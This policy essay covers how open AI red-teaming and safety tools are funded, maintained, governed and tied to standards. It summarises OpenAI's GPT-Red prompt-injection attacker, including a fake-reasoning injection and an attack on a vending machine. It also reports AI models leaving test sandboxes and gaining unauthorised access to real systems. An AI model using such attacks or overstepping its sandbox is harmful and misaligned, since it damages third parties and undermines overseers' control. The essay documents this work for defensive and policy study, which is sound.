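### Reuse, gaps and abandoned projects

garak resembles the tool in the first row, because other companies do build on it. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, used it to make a testing harness that tries increasingly complex jailbreaks on a customer's model. Red Hat offers the harness as a technology preview in version 3.4 of its AI product and combines it with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. The example also shows how an extension can get funded without the original maker. Red Hat has paying customers, so it can recover the cost of the work. Users in a poor country with a language that few companies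 serve are less likely to find such a sponsor.

Language coverage has the gaps one would expect from the example. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* notes that most safety tools and benchmarks centre on English. A model that behaves safely in English may break the same policy in a language with less training data. More than 200 safety evaluations existed by 2025, but the vast majority covered only text, not images, audio or video. A missing incentive could explain the language gaps, but so could a shortage of test data and of speakers who can label the responses, both of which may be hard to find for less common languages even with money available.

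Some companies do spend money on wider coverage. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks and improve testing. Microsoft sells its products around the world, so it benefits from learning how they fail in other regions. Other developers would benefit most if the resulting tests were also added to PyRIT.

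Counterfit is the clearest case of a tool whose maker stopped developing it. Microsoft released it in May 2021 to test older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images or detect credit fraud. When Ecosyste.ms last collected data on the project, in March 2025, nobody had updated the code since October 4, 2023, and 24 issues were open. Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, though it still had value for traditional systems. Banks still use traditional systems to detect fraud, so the tool's value to outsiders probably fell less than its value to Microsoft. In April 2026 the project's page was still online with no notice that work had stopped, so a newcomer could easily take it for a supported product.

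Meta has not abandoned Purple Llama, but it may have less reason to maintain it. Meta added several guardrails to the project in April 2025, when it released LlamaFirewall, a framework that The Hacker News (2025) describes as protection against jailbreaks, hidden instructions and insecure code. A year later Meta launched Muse Spark, which outsiders could not download, unlike the earlier Llama models. Fortune (2026) called it "primarily an in-house tool", at least for now. When VentureBeat asked about Llama, Meta said the current models would stay available and did not mention future ones. Free guardrails make open models more attractive to developers, so they are less useful to a company that is turning to closed models.

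In June 2026 Meta still listed Purple Llama as an active project, although it had archived the code repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama. An earlier copy of Meta's list showed that Purple Llama was last updated on December 23, 2025. That update is recent enough to count as maintenance, but attacks on AI systems can change a lot in half a year.

A wider survey found a similar pattern. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Tamburri (2026) examined 28 GitHub projects that test whether machine-learning systems withstand difficult or hostile inputs, and found that sustained activity was concentrated in a small subset. Low activity doesn't always mean neglect, since a finished program for a stable problem may need few changes. But attacks on AI systems change, so a security tool that isn't updated will gradually stop testing for the ones people use.

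### Five developers of safety benchmarks

*Between Rigor and Reality* examines why people who make safety benchmarks do or don't maintain them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers by video for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. Between them they had built tests on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

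Only one of the five, the developer with the expiry dates, regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because the work would take too much time and money for too little reward. One had meant to keep improving his, and had put it on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but he never found out whether other developers were using it and lost the incentive to continue. Another needed new data that was hard to get.

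The invented example leaves out a problem, the lack of feedback. A company that sells software learns from its sales how much customers want it, but a developer who gives a benchmark away may not know that it is worth $10 million to other people, or that there is therefore a case for asking them for money.

The developers in industry described evaluating safety with internal tests that changed constantly in response to red teaming, user logs and complaints. They did not rely on published benchmarks. A company has good reason to pay for such tests because it uses the results to make decisions about its own products. But companies rarely share these tests, so outsiders may be unable to use the best-maintained ones.

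The five interviews help explain how neglect happens, but they are too few to show how common it is. The researchers found participants through social media and their own professional networks, and people with other experiences may not have replied. Benchmarks also differ from the large companies' software, such as garak and PyRIT. Both tools had new releases in late 2026, as one would expect of tools that their makers use themselves.

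### Withheld tools and help for attackers

A company can also build a tool and keep it private. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published on July 15, 2026, describes an AI model that the company trained to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

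In a separate test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only about one in 2,000 of its direct attacks now gets past GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of that model, so the training worked against GPT-Red, but a different attacker might do better.

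OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), will not. The company says it keeps the model separate from its products so that attackers cannot gain the model's abilities. This is a serious reason, and withholding GPT-Red also helps OpenAI commercially, because rivals cannot use it to strengthen their own models. An outsider cannot tell how much each consideration mattered. Either way, OpenAI's customers benefit from a sturdier model, while a shop whose assistant runs on another company's model does not. Even a public release would have left many people out, because OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs, and a model this large can be expensive to use.

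The worry about attackers applies to the free tools too. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) likened Counterfit to Metasploit, a well-known program for breaking into computers, and reported that people could use it to try to "evade and steal AI models". A thief can run PyRIT against the shop's assistant as easily as the shop can, and automation saves the thief some of the work.

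The usual reply is that attackers gain less than defenders from released tools. Microsoft loaded Counterfit with attack algorithms that researchers had already published, so a capable attacker could have found them anyway, while the shop may have nobody who reads such research. The shop can also test its assistant before launch and fix the flaws it finds, so the same attacks no longer work for the thief.

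This reply works well for known attacks and for developers who run the tests. It is weaker when the tool finds new attacks, or when thousands of systems remain unrepaired. A partial solution is to hold back a new attack until developers have had time to defend against it. OpenAI did something close to this with an attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red. The attacker inserts fake reasoning that the model mistakes for its own. This had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI described it publicly once the rate against its newest model was below 10%. Other developers could then test for it, but anyone still running GPT-5.1 was exposed to a published attack.

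### Ways to pay for what is missing

In the invented example, a government could get the language extension built by giving the company a little over $0.8 million a year, and the public would gain $4 million from it. The right sum is hard to find because the company knows what the extension is worth to it and the government doesn't. The company could claim that the extension was worthless to it and ask for the full $1 million. It could also ask for help with the basic tool, which it would have built anyway, and then the grant would buy nothing new.

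Public money achieves more when it comes from people who were not already contributing or pays for work that no company would do. Bergstrom and colleagues proved that a small transfer of wealth between contributors to a public good leaves its total supply unchanged, because those who lose money give less and those who receive it give more. By the same logic, if a government taxed the companies that already support a tool and spent the money on that tool, the companies might cut their own spending by as much as they paid in tax.

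*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes beyond grants and proposes that governments fund the tests for the most capable models as they fund other scientific measurement, through institutes like NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The law would protect these institutes from the companies whose systems they test. This arrangement would remove the conflict of interest that would remain with a grant to NVIDIA or Microsoft. It would also be expensive, because the institutes would have to keep replacing old tests and hire leading professionals to write new ones. The American centre's budget for fiscal 2026, at most $10 million, would cover only 12 grants of $0.8 million, with almost nothing left for its other work.

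The industry could also pool its money. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses funded by compulsory "light dues", which kept shipowners from waiting for somebody else to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests a modern way to do the same. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, they would in effect have to join a common venture in safety research. The mutual would have a reason to fund good tests, since fewer accidents would mean fewer claims. But the premiums may weigh most on small firms, and if the largest companies ran the mutual, they would again decide which harms to test for.

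A third approach is to certify tools that serve the public. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank set up in 2019, keeps a register of open software, data, content and AI systems. To get in, a project must meet the Digital Public Goods Standard. Its nine indicators cover:

- relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- an approved open licence
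- clear ownership
- independence from closed components
- documentation
- a way to export data that does not identify anyone
- compliance with privacy and other laws
- use of open standards and good practice
- design that avoids harm.

The register held 241 verified goods at the beginning of 2026, according to the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). A few AI systems were under tentative review, but none had received formal recognition.

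garak and PyRIT have suitable licences and could apply as software, though they would have to explain what a vulnerability scanner does for goals such as ending hunger. If a test depended on one company's paid judge, the applicant would have to show that an open alternative worked without major changes. Llama Guard would have a harder time, because its licence is not an approved one.

Certification could help a health ministry choose between tools and could also create demand for them. A working group of the alliance recommended that applicants with AI systems provide evidence of testing for bias and security, and free tools could help produce that evidence. But Stinckwich and colleagues warn that applicants still largely report on themselves and that nobody has set up an independent check.

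None of the nine indicators requires anyone to fund a tool's upkeep, so a project could qualify and then go unmaintained, as Counterfit did. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend that funders tie renewed support to regular reports on results. They also want public computing power, training data in local languages, and people in each country who can evaluate AI systems before a government adopts them. These would cost far more than certifying a tool, but they would provide resources that an open licence does not.

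## Who controls a tool after its release

A health ministry that picks a certified tool from a register will still be affected by changes in the next version. The tool's steward, the organisation that decides what goes into a shared tool and pays for its upkeep, will choose which tests that version runs, which judge marks the responses and which bugs can wait. NVIDIA is still the steward of garak, and Microsoft of PyRIT. Two other well-known tools changed hands in 2026. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March, and Anthropic handed Petri to a nonprofit in May.

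### What an open licence guarantees

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, change and share the code, and sell products that contain it. Users have to keep the copyright and licence notices and meet few other conditions. These permissions last, so the online shop could keep using its current version of garak even if NVIDIA began to charge for the tool.

A steward that owns the copyright can publish later versions under a stricter licence, or stop publishing them. Both licences allow closed products to contain open code, so the steward could usually keep outsiders' contributions in those versions.

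An open licence also gives users no say in the steward's plans. Suppose the shop's engineers write a better courier probe and offer it to garak. NVIDIA can accept it, ask for changes or not respond. The engineers can add the probe to their own copy, but it reaches garak's other users only if NVIDIA adds it to the main version. The steward also chooses the default tests, which many users never change.

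Apache 2.0 expressly withholds permission to use the owner's trademarks, so a company that sold an altered garak would probably have to rename it. Neither licence requires anyone to keep a server running, which is a problem when a tool runs partly on the steward's computers.

### What it takes to fork a tool

Users who dislike a steward's decisions can fork the tool, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Copying takes minutes, but the new group then needs a name, a place to publish, people to review contributions and someone to fix security holes at short notice. It also has to persuade users to switch. Each time the original changes, the group has to decide whether to adopt the change, which gets harder as the two versions grow apart.

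When OpenAI moved to buy Astral, which makes popular tools for Python programmers, one developer in the forum discussion *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* thought a fork was the worst that could happen, "provided enough people gather around such efforts". That condition is hard to meet, because every unhappy user would rather somebody else ran the fork. Whoever controls a tool can therefore make many decisions that slightly annoy thousands of users, with little risk of losing them.

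Forks do better when a few large companies have enough at stake to pay for them. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, switched to a more restrictive licence. Within about a week the Linux Foundation had launched a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle, and a year later Redis offered an open-source licence again. Banks and cloud companies might do the same for a safety tool they relied on every day, but a group of charities probably could not.

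### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as the spare-time project of Ian Webster, who led AI engineering at the chat company Discord. It became a company in 2024 and raised about $23.4 million, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. OpenAI also said it would keep developing the free tool.

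The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, made a more specific promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, telling users that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. The commitment to support many providers is more informative, because an MIT-licensed tool that worked properly only with OpenAI's models would still be open source.

Accounts of how many people the purchase affected vary widely, though all the figures come from Promptfoo itself. Webster and D'Angelo said that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, relied on it. The Next Web gave more than 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, and Promptfoo has elsewhere claimed 300,000 developers. The figures differ partly because The Next Web's date from a funding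 round in July 2025. The company counts also differ because The Next Web's covers companies running Promptfoo's paid platform, whereas a "team" that relies on the tool may be a few engineers using the free version.

OpenAI now employs the people who decide what goes into the tool. Outsiders can still propose changes, as more than 248 contributors had by the time of the purchase, but OpenAI's staff can reject the changes.

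So far the company has kept its main promises. Agent Security Index found on November 9 that Promptfoo still had its MIT licence, that its latest release was two weeks old and that its code had changed that day. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its product for testing AI applications, and advised customers to move to Promptfoo. Evals was due to shut down on November 30, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI now has a new reason to maintain the free tool, because its customers depend on it. But it also offers large customers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, and so has a reason to put the best new features there.

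Promptfoo's ordinary quality tests run on the user's machine, but its red teaming normally relies on Promptfoo's servers to write the attacks and grade the responses, and the promise to stay open source doesn't cover those servers. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, users can substitute their own models for some tests. Others, including the tests for bias and the medical and financial tests, run only through Promptfoo's servers. A bank or hospital that forked the code would therefore lose some of the tests it most needed and have to write replacements. A rival of OpenAI may also hesitate to use the servers because it would be sending a description of its product, perhaps an unreleased one, to a company that OpenAI owns.

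The free version is also limited to 10,000 probes a month, and Promptfoo counts each request to the target as a probe. The shop would use a tenth of its allowance by sending its assistant 1,000 single messages, and all of it by holding 1,000 conversations of ten messages each. Promptfoo would then block new scans until the first of the next month. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* gives the cost of running the models as the reason for the limit, and the company sells larger allowances to businesses. That reason makes sense for tests that run on Promptfoo's computers, but the limit also applies to users who run everything on their own. A programmer could legally remove a limit written into the downloaded code, but the licence doesn't give anyone the right to unlimited use of the servers.

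Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* already set the limit at 10,000 in September 2025, six months before OpenAI bought the company. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* names OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default judge, which marks responses unless the user picks another model, and GPT-5 already had that role at the time of the purchase. Promptfoo had chosen a business model with a cap on free use while it was still independent, which suggests that investors and server bills can shape a tool much as an owner does.

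Other testing companies have found buyers too. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler's purchase of SPLX, Anaconda's purchase of Enkrypt AI and CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Dreadnode. Zscaler and CrowdStrike are security companies, and Anaconda sells data science software. OpenAI differs from these buyers because its models are among those that Promptfoo's users most often want to test.

### Petri moves to a nonprofit

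Anthropic gave up control of its AI testing tool Petri by handing it to Meridian Labs, as *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on May 8. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to remain "independent of any AI lab" so that people across the industry would regard its results as neutral.

Anthropic's first Petri results gave grounds for concern because they ranked its own model first on scenarios that the company had assembled itself. Even without any cheating, Anthropic's staff may have tended to think of failures that they had already trained Claude to avoid.

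Meridian Labs now decides which scenarios and scoring dimensions the main version of Petri includes. It develops the tool with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, a public body. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and will presumably keep suggesting changes, but it can no longer approve them.

A company can still influence a nonprofit it does not own. Anthropic did not say who funds Meridian, who sits on its board or who can replace the directors when it announced the transfer. If most of the money came from Anthropic, Meridian might hesitate to add a scenario that Claude fails badly. Meridian could risk offending any one funder if several rival developers and a public agency shared the cost. Without these facts, outsiders can tell that Anthropic has given up direct control, but not how much influence it has kept.

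Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to other software. But the steward of a safety test needs more protection from its supporters than the steward of a protocol does, because companies that use the same test each want to score well, while companies that use a protocol mostly want it to work.

### ROOST's board and its funders

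ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) has been a nonprofit from the start and launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025. It gives online platforms and AI developers free software for finding abuse, with an initial focus on child sexual abuse material. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord raised more than $27 million for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). François's *Launching ROOST* puts the initial funding at $28 million. The partner companies also supply technical expertise, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*.

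Some of the companies that pay for the tools will also use them. This can help, because a platform that deals with abusive images every day knows what the software has to do. But their funding can also steer the work towards problems that large platforms share and away from those that embarrass them.

ROOST announced its first board on December 22, 2025. Its president, Camille François, who is first author on the Columbia Convening's paper on open AI safety, listed seven directors in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*. One of them, Vincent Courson, works at Google, which Alphabet owns. The other six include Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs; and Angela Lungati, who runs the nonprofit software organisation Ushahidi. If each director has one vote, no funder has close to a majority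 of the votes.

The board oversees ROOST's long-term strategy and independence, while staff and contributors presumably make the daily choices, such as which images a detector should flag. François writes that the communities that rely on the tools will govern them, but she does not describe how those communities could choose or remove a director. Dissatisfied funders can simply decline to give more, and ROOST will eventually need more than its initial $28 million. Even so, outsiders know more about who runs and funds ROOST than Anthropic told them about Meridian.

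### NVIDIA's alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and its partners launched in July 2026, is more loosely organized than any of these. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* calls it a "movement" to develop and share open technologies. The announcement gives a mission and a long list of partners but mentions no charter, board, common budget or voting rules. Amazon joined on August 4 and is now listed with Microsoft, IBM and SpaceXAI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list.

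Alliance members mostly continue to run the tools they contribute, such as garak and PyRIT, and NVIDIA's announcements do not give other members a vote on what those tools test for. If NVIDIA lost interest in garak, its membership would not oblige it to keep paying for the work. Somebody else could take over the code, but the alliance has not said who would.

Because the alliance is loosely organised, members can join without negotiating over ownership, and a mistake by one company does not stop the others. NVIDIA emphasises avoiding a single point of failure, and more than 120 organisations with their own tools are less fragile than one, but they are also less able to settle disagreements. If garak and PyRIT counted the same response differently, no alliance committee would have the authority to decide which was right.

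The alliance's most collaborative project so far is its draft guidelines for reporting AI incidents. A working group that includes NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat is writing them with the Linux Foundation, which published the first draft for comment. The Linux Foundation joined the alliance as a member, and joining did not give it ownership of the other members' tools. But the request for comments gives outsiders a formal way to object, which they do not have when NVIDIA changes garak's default probes.

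### When a shared test environment fails

Some tests need a realistic environment as well as software. For example, a developer testing whether a model can break into computer networks has to give it a network to attack. Outside specialists build some of these environments. If one has a fault, the developer may not know, and the fault can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a fault in an environment from the evaluation company Irregular. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to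 three organisations. In the most serious case, the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Neither company noticed at the time. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. This was apparently the same break-in that NVIDIA cites in arguing for open security tools. Anthropic found all three incidents by July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

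Anthropic publicly wrote that both companies could have prevented the incidents, for example by checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran, but that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular began its own investigation, and Anthropic opened talks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the METR review as still being planned.

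This response was fairly open but voluntary. Anthropic chose what to review, when to publish and whom to ask for a second opinion, and it mentions no regulator in its account that required any of this. Another developer with the same fault could have blamed its supplier or kept quiet. A smaller one might not have had the staff to review 141,006 transcripts. A supplier that worked for several developers could make the same mistake in all their tests.

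Responsibility is even less clear when the environment is free software. Anthropic can demand stricter checks from its contractors, and it said it would. A company that downloads a test environment under an MIT licence has no such contract and no warranty. If its test damaged someone else's system, the company would probably be solely responsible. A regulator that required developers to use a particular environment would therefore need to decide in advance who checks that it is sealed off and who must warn the victims if it is not.

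Putting a government in charge would not remove the danger. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. An ordinary Petri audit avoids this problem because the target's commands never run, but this makes it easier for the target to recognise the audit as a test.

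### Whether rivals can keep a tool honest

The most obvious objection to company stewardship is that OpenAI now controls Promptfoo, a tool that people use to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'. When OpenAI bought it, TinyFish, an AI company that publishes a newsletter, argued that Promptfoo had been unusual because it did not belong to anyone it evaluated. TinyFish also pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the free project and its commercial platform. OpenAI's control could matter even if nobody rigged a test, because a manager might decide several months in a row that a feature for Frontier was more urgent than support for a competitor's new model.

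Defenders of open tools reply that rivals can read the code. This is a serious answer, because rivals have the strongest motive to find favouritism and are among the best qualified to recognise it. Promptfoo lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. If OpenAI altered a published test to suit its own models, the change would appear in the project's public history, and Anthropic would have good reason to point it out.

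Rivals can also check the judge for bias without knowing how it works. They could collect responses from several companies' models and have GPT-5 and judge models from two other companies mark them all. If OpenAI's models did better only when GPT-5 was the judge, users would have a reason to replace it. People would still have to label a sample by hand, since judge models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

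Reading the code is less useful for the parts that run on Promptfoo's servers. Outsiders can see the attacks the servers return, but not how OpenAI produces them or whether it has recently changed the method. If the hosted bias tests became milder, a rival might see failure rates fall without knowing whether the models had improved or the tests had weakened.

Competition also gives little protection when the rivals have the same interest. If a test for discrimination in hiring would embarrass every large developer, Anthropic and Google gain nothing by complaining that Promptfoo handles the test badly. Job applicants do have a reason to complain, but they do not read testing software and have no vote on it. Universities and advocacy groups can examine the software on their behalf, but they need someone to fund the work.

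A rival that finds a problem cannot make the steward fix it, but it can publish what it found, change its own copy or organise a fork. A regulator could do more with the same freedoms. It could keep a copy of one fixed version of Promptfoo, choose its own judge and refuse results from hosted tests that it could not inspect, without OpenAI's permission. But it would then have to pay somebody to add new attacks to its copy, or else keep testing new systems against old attacks.

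## How tools and formal standards connect

A regulator could use Promptfoo to measure how often an AI system fails, but it would still need a rule for which results are acceptable. In the European Union, formal standards are supposed to help supply that rule. Standards committees need workable tests, and companies have many to offer, but the committees are years behind the software.

### How a formal standard is made

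If several countries wanted an international standard for checking whether an AI assistant reveals one customer's orders to another, a national standards body would submit a proposal to ISO and IEC. The other members of the joint AI committee would vote on whether to take it up. If enough of them agreed and promised to provide experts, those experts would write a draft. They would have to agree on questions that NVIDIA can settle alone for garak, such as how many attempts a test needs and whether a reply that mentions another customer's purchase counts as a leak if it contains no order code.

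The committee's members comment on the draft, and the experts must address each comment. Once the text is nearly final, the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote, and many first consult companies, universities and the public in their own countries. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries vote, 8 votes against will block it. After publication, the members review the standard at least every five years and can confirm, revise or withdraw it.

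*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO and IEC standards usually take 24 to 36 months, and that those of IEEE, a professional association of engineers, usually take 18 to 48 months. Petri reached version 3.0 seven months after its first release. If a committee wrote particular jailbreaks into its first draft, developers would probably have trained their models to resist them long before the standard was published. The committee could avoid much of this problem by standardising what changes slowly, such as how to check a judge against human labels, and leaving the attacks to software. The standard would then depend on somebody keeping the software up to date.

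### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

European standards go through similar steps, but some also have legal force. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and the administration of justice. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal.

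A company that sells software for ranking job applicants doesn't have to follow the harmonised standard, but if it doesn't, it has to show in some other way that its software is accurate and secure enough. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so it can matter almost as much as the law. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the online shop's assistant, because answering questions about orders is not on the high-risk list.

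Under Article 41 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can issue its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate ones. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as binding technical guidance, though the Act lets a company use a different solution if it can justify that solution as at least equivalent. To write the specifications, the Commission would need the expertise it had sought from the standards bodies.

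The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The two bodies published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. That standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. A garak report could be one of the company's records, but it could not show that the company conforms.

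Lawmakers cited the missing standards as one reason for a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for AI in hiring and the other listed uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not fix. A job applicant might object for the opposite reason, since employers can keep using ranking software for another year without the protections the Act promised.

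This is good evidence that standards committees struggle to keep up with AI, as Ball predicted, but weaker evidence that company tools can replace them. PyRIT was available while the committees were missing their deadlines, and Petri came out two months after the second. But neither tool could give a company the legal presumption, and lawmakers postponed the duties rather than accept results from such tools.

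The finished standards may also set no minimum level of performance. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the accuracy standard as providing general metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Two makers of hiring software could therefore follow it equally well with very different error rates. In most cases they would also assess their own conformity, because the Act requires an outside assessor only in limited circumstances. It can even be hard to decide whether the duties apply, since experts in a study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues could not conclusively classify almost 40% of 106 uses of AI. The complement view relies on standards to set how good a test result must be, and the European ones may leave much of that to the companies.

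For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points developers instead to a Code of Practice from July 2025, which took nine months to write and involved more than a thousand participants. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. The code asks developers to choose evaluation methods that are "appropriate" or state of the art and to justify the choice. Company tools can have much influence here, because a developer could offer a Petri audit as its state-of-the-art method, and an official who disagreed would have to name a better one.

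The European standardisation system may also change. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### From a list of software parts to an ISO standard

SPDX is the best example of a specification that started outside the formal bodies and became an international standard. It is a format for listing the components of a piece of software, along with where each came from and its licence. The shop could use such a list to check whether its assistant ran on a server program with a known vulnerability. A community hosted by the Linux Foundation developed the format and had used it successfully for years before the national bodies in ISO and IEC voted to adopt it as ISO/IEC 5962:2021.

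The original format had no good way to describe an AI model's training data or training process. In 2021 the SPDX community set up a working group to fix this. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom took part, report that the group considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36. It made only 11 compulsory so that real projects could fill them in. A year of public consultation began in May 2023. Outsiders proposed 20 changes to the AI material, and the group accepted 16. The new fields came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0.

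To test the format, Rajbahadur and colleagues compared it with the information the AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems and testing them in real-world conditions. The format could represent 13 of the 14 items. The exception was the relationship between the parties involved in testing, which matters if a regulator wants to know whether a developer tested its own system. Staff at a large software company found that the fields could supply every entry in the firm's internal ethics and legal checklists, but they could fill in only 40% of the fields automatically for models from other companies. These results are encouraging, but they come from the format's developers, who may not be neutral.

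SPDX can record a test but not run one. It has fields for a model's test scores, the cut-off used for a score and an assessment of safety risk. A red team could use these fields to show that it counted only the worst responses as failures, and a reader could then see why another team reported a higher failure rate for the same model. SPDX does not define an acceptable failure rate.

The AI fields are newer than ISO/IEC 5962:2021, so a customer who asks a supplier to follow that standard is not asking for them. They also compete with CycloneDX, a similar format from the security nonprofit OWASP that another standards body, Ecma, has adopted. Rajbahadur and colleagues prefer the community route to the formal one partly because it allows faster revisions. But their own group took roughly three years from its first meetings to a release, about as long as ISO and IEC usually need for a standard.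 The advantage was that people could try out drafts along the way.

### Gifts to the Coalition for Secure AI

Google and Cisco have donated some of their security work to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a step that could lead to a formal standard. CoSAI is an industry project under OASIS Open, a nonprofit consortium that develops standards and open-source software. In September 2025, Google donated data from its security framework, including a risk map. CoSAI (2025) describes the map as a way to identify, analyse and reduce security risks in AI systems, with a common vocabulary for weaknesses that ordinary software checks often miss.

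Cisco followed in February 2026 with CodeGuard, a set of rules for AI coding assistants. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) lists the mistakes the rules are meant to prevent, such as leaving passwords in the code or forgetting to check who is logged in. If the shop's engineers had built their order database with an assistant that followed such rules, it might have restricted each customer to their own orders from the start, and the courier story would have failed.

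Giving work to the coalition goes further than publishing it under an open licence. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require contributors to promise not to enforce patents against people who implement a specification that includes their work. Without such a promise, a company could get its method into a standard and then charge everyone who followed it. The rules also set out how donated work can advance:

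1. The project's governing board approves it as an official release, after giving contributors 14 days' notice.
2. The board approves it as a project specification, which takes a special majority and at least two sponsors with seats on the board.
3. After three statements from users of the specification, the board can nominate it as an OASIS Standard. It then goes through public review and a call for consent.
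4. OASIS can submit the standard to a formal body such as ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union.

The board is not allowed to declare any one piece of software the official or privileged way to follow a specification. CodeGuard's rules could therefore become a standard without giving Cisco a monopoly on the software that applies them.

National bodies would have little room to change the text at the last step. According to OASIS Open's *Submission of an OASIS Standard to a de jure standards authority*, formal approval must not require changes that would make the approved version and the OASIS version "materially differ", and the OASIS committee normally keeps the right to maintain the standard. Countries that disliked a company's choice of risks could vote against the standard, but they could not easily change which risks it lists. Companies that contribute early therefore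 have an advantage that the final vote does not remove.

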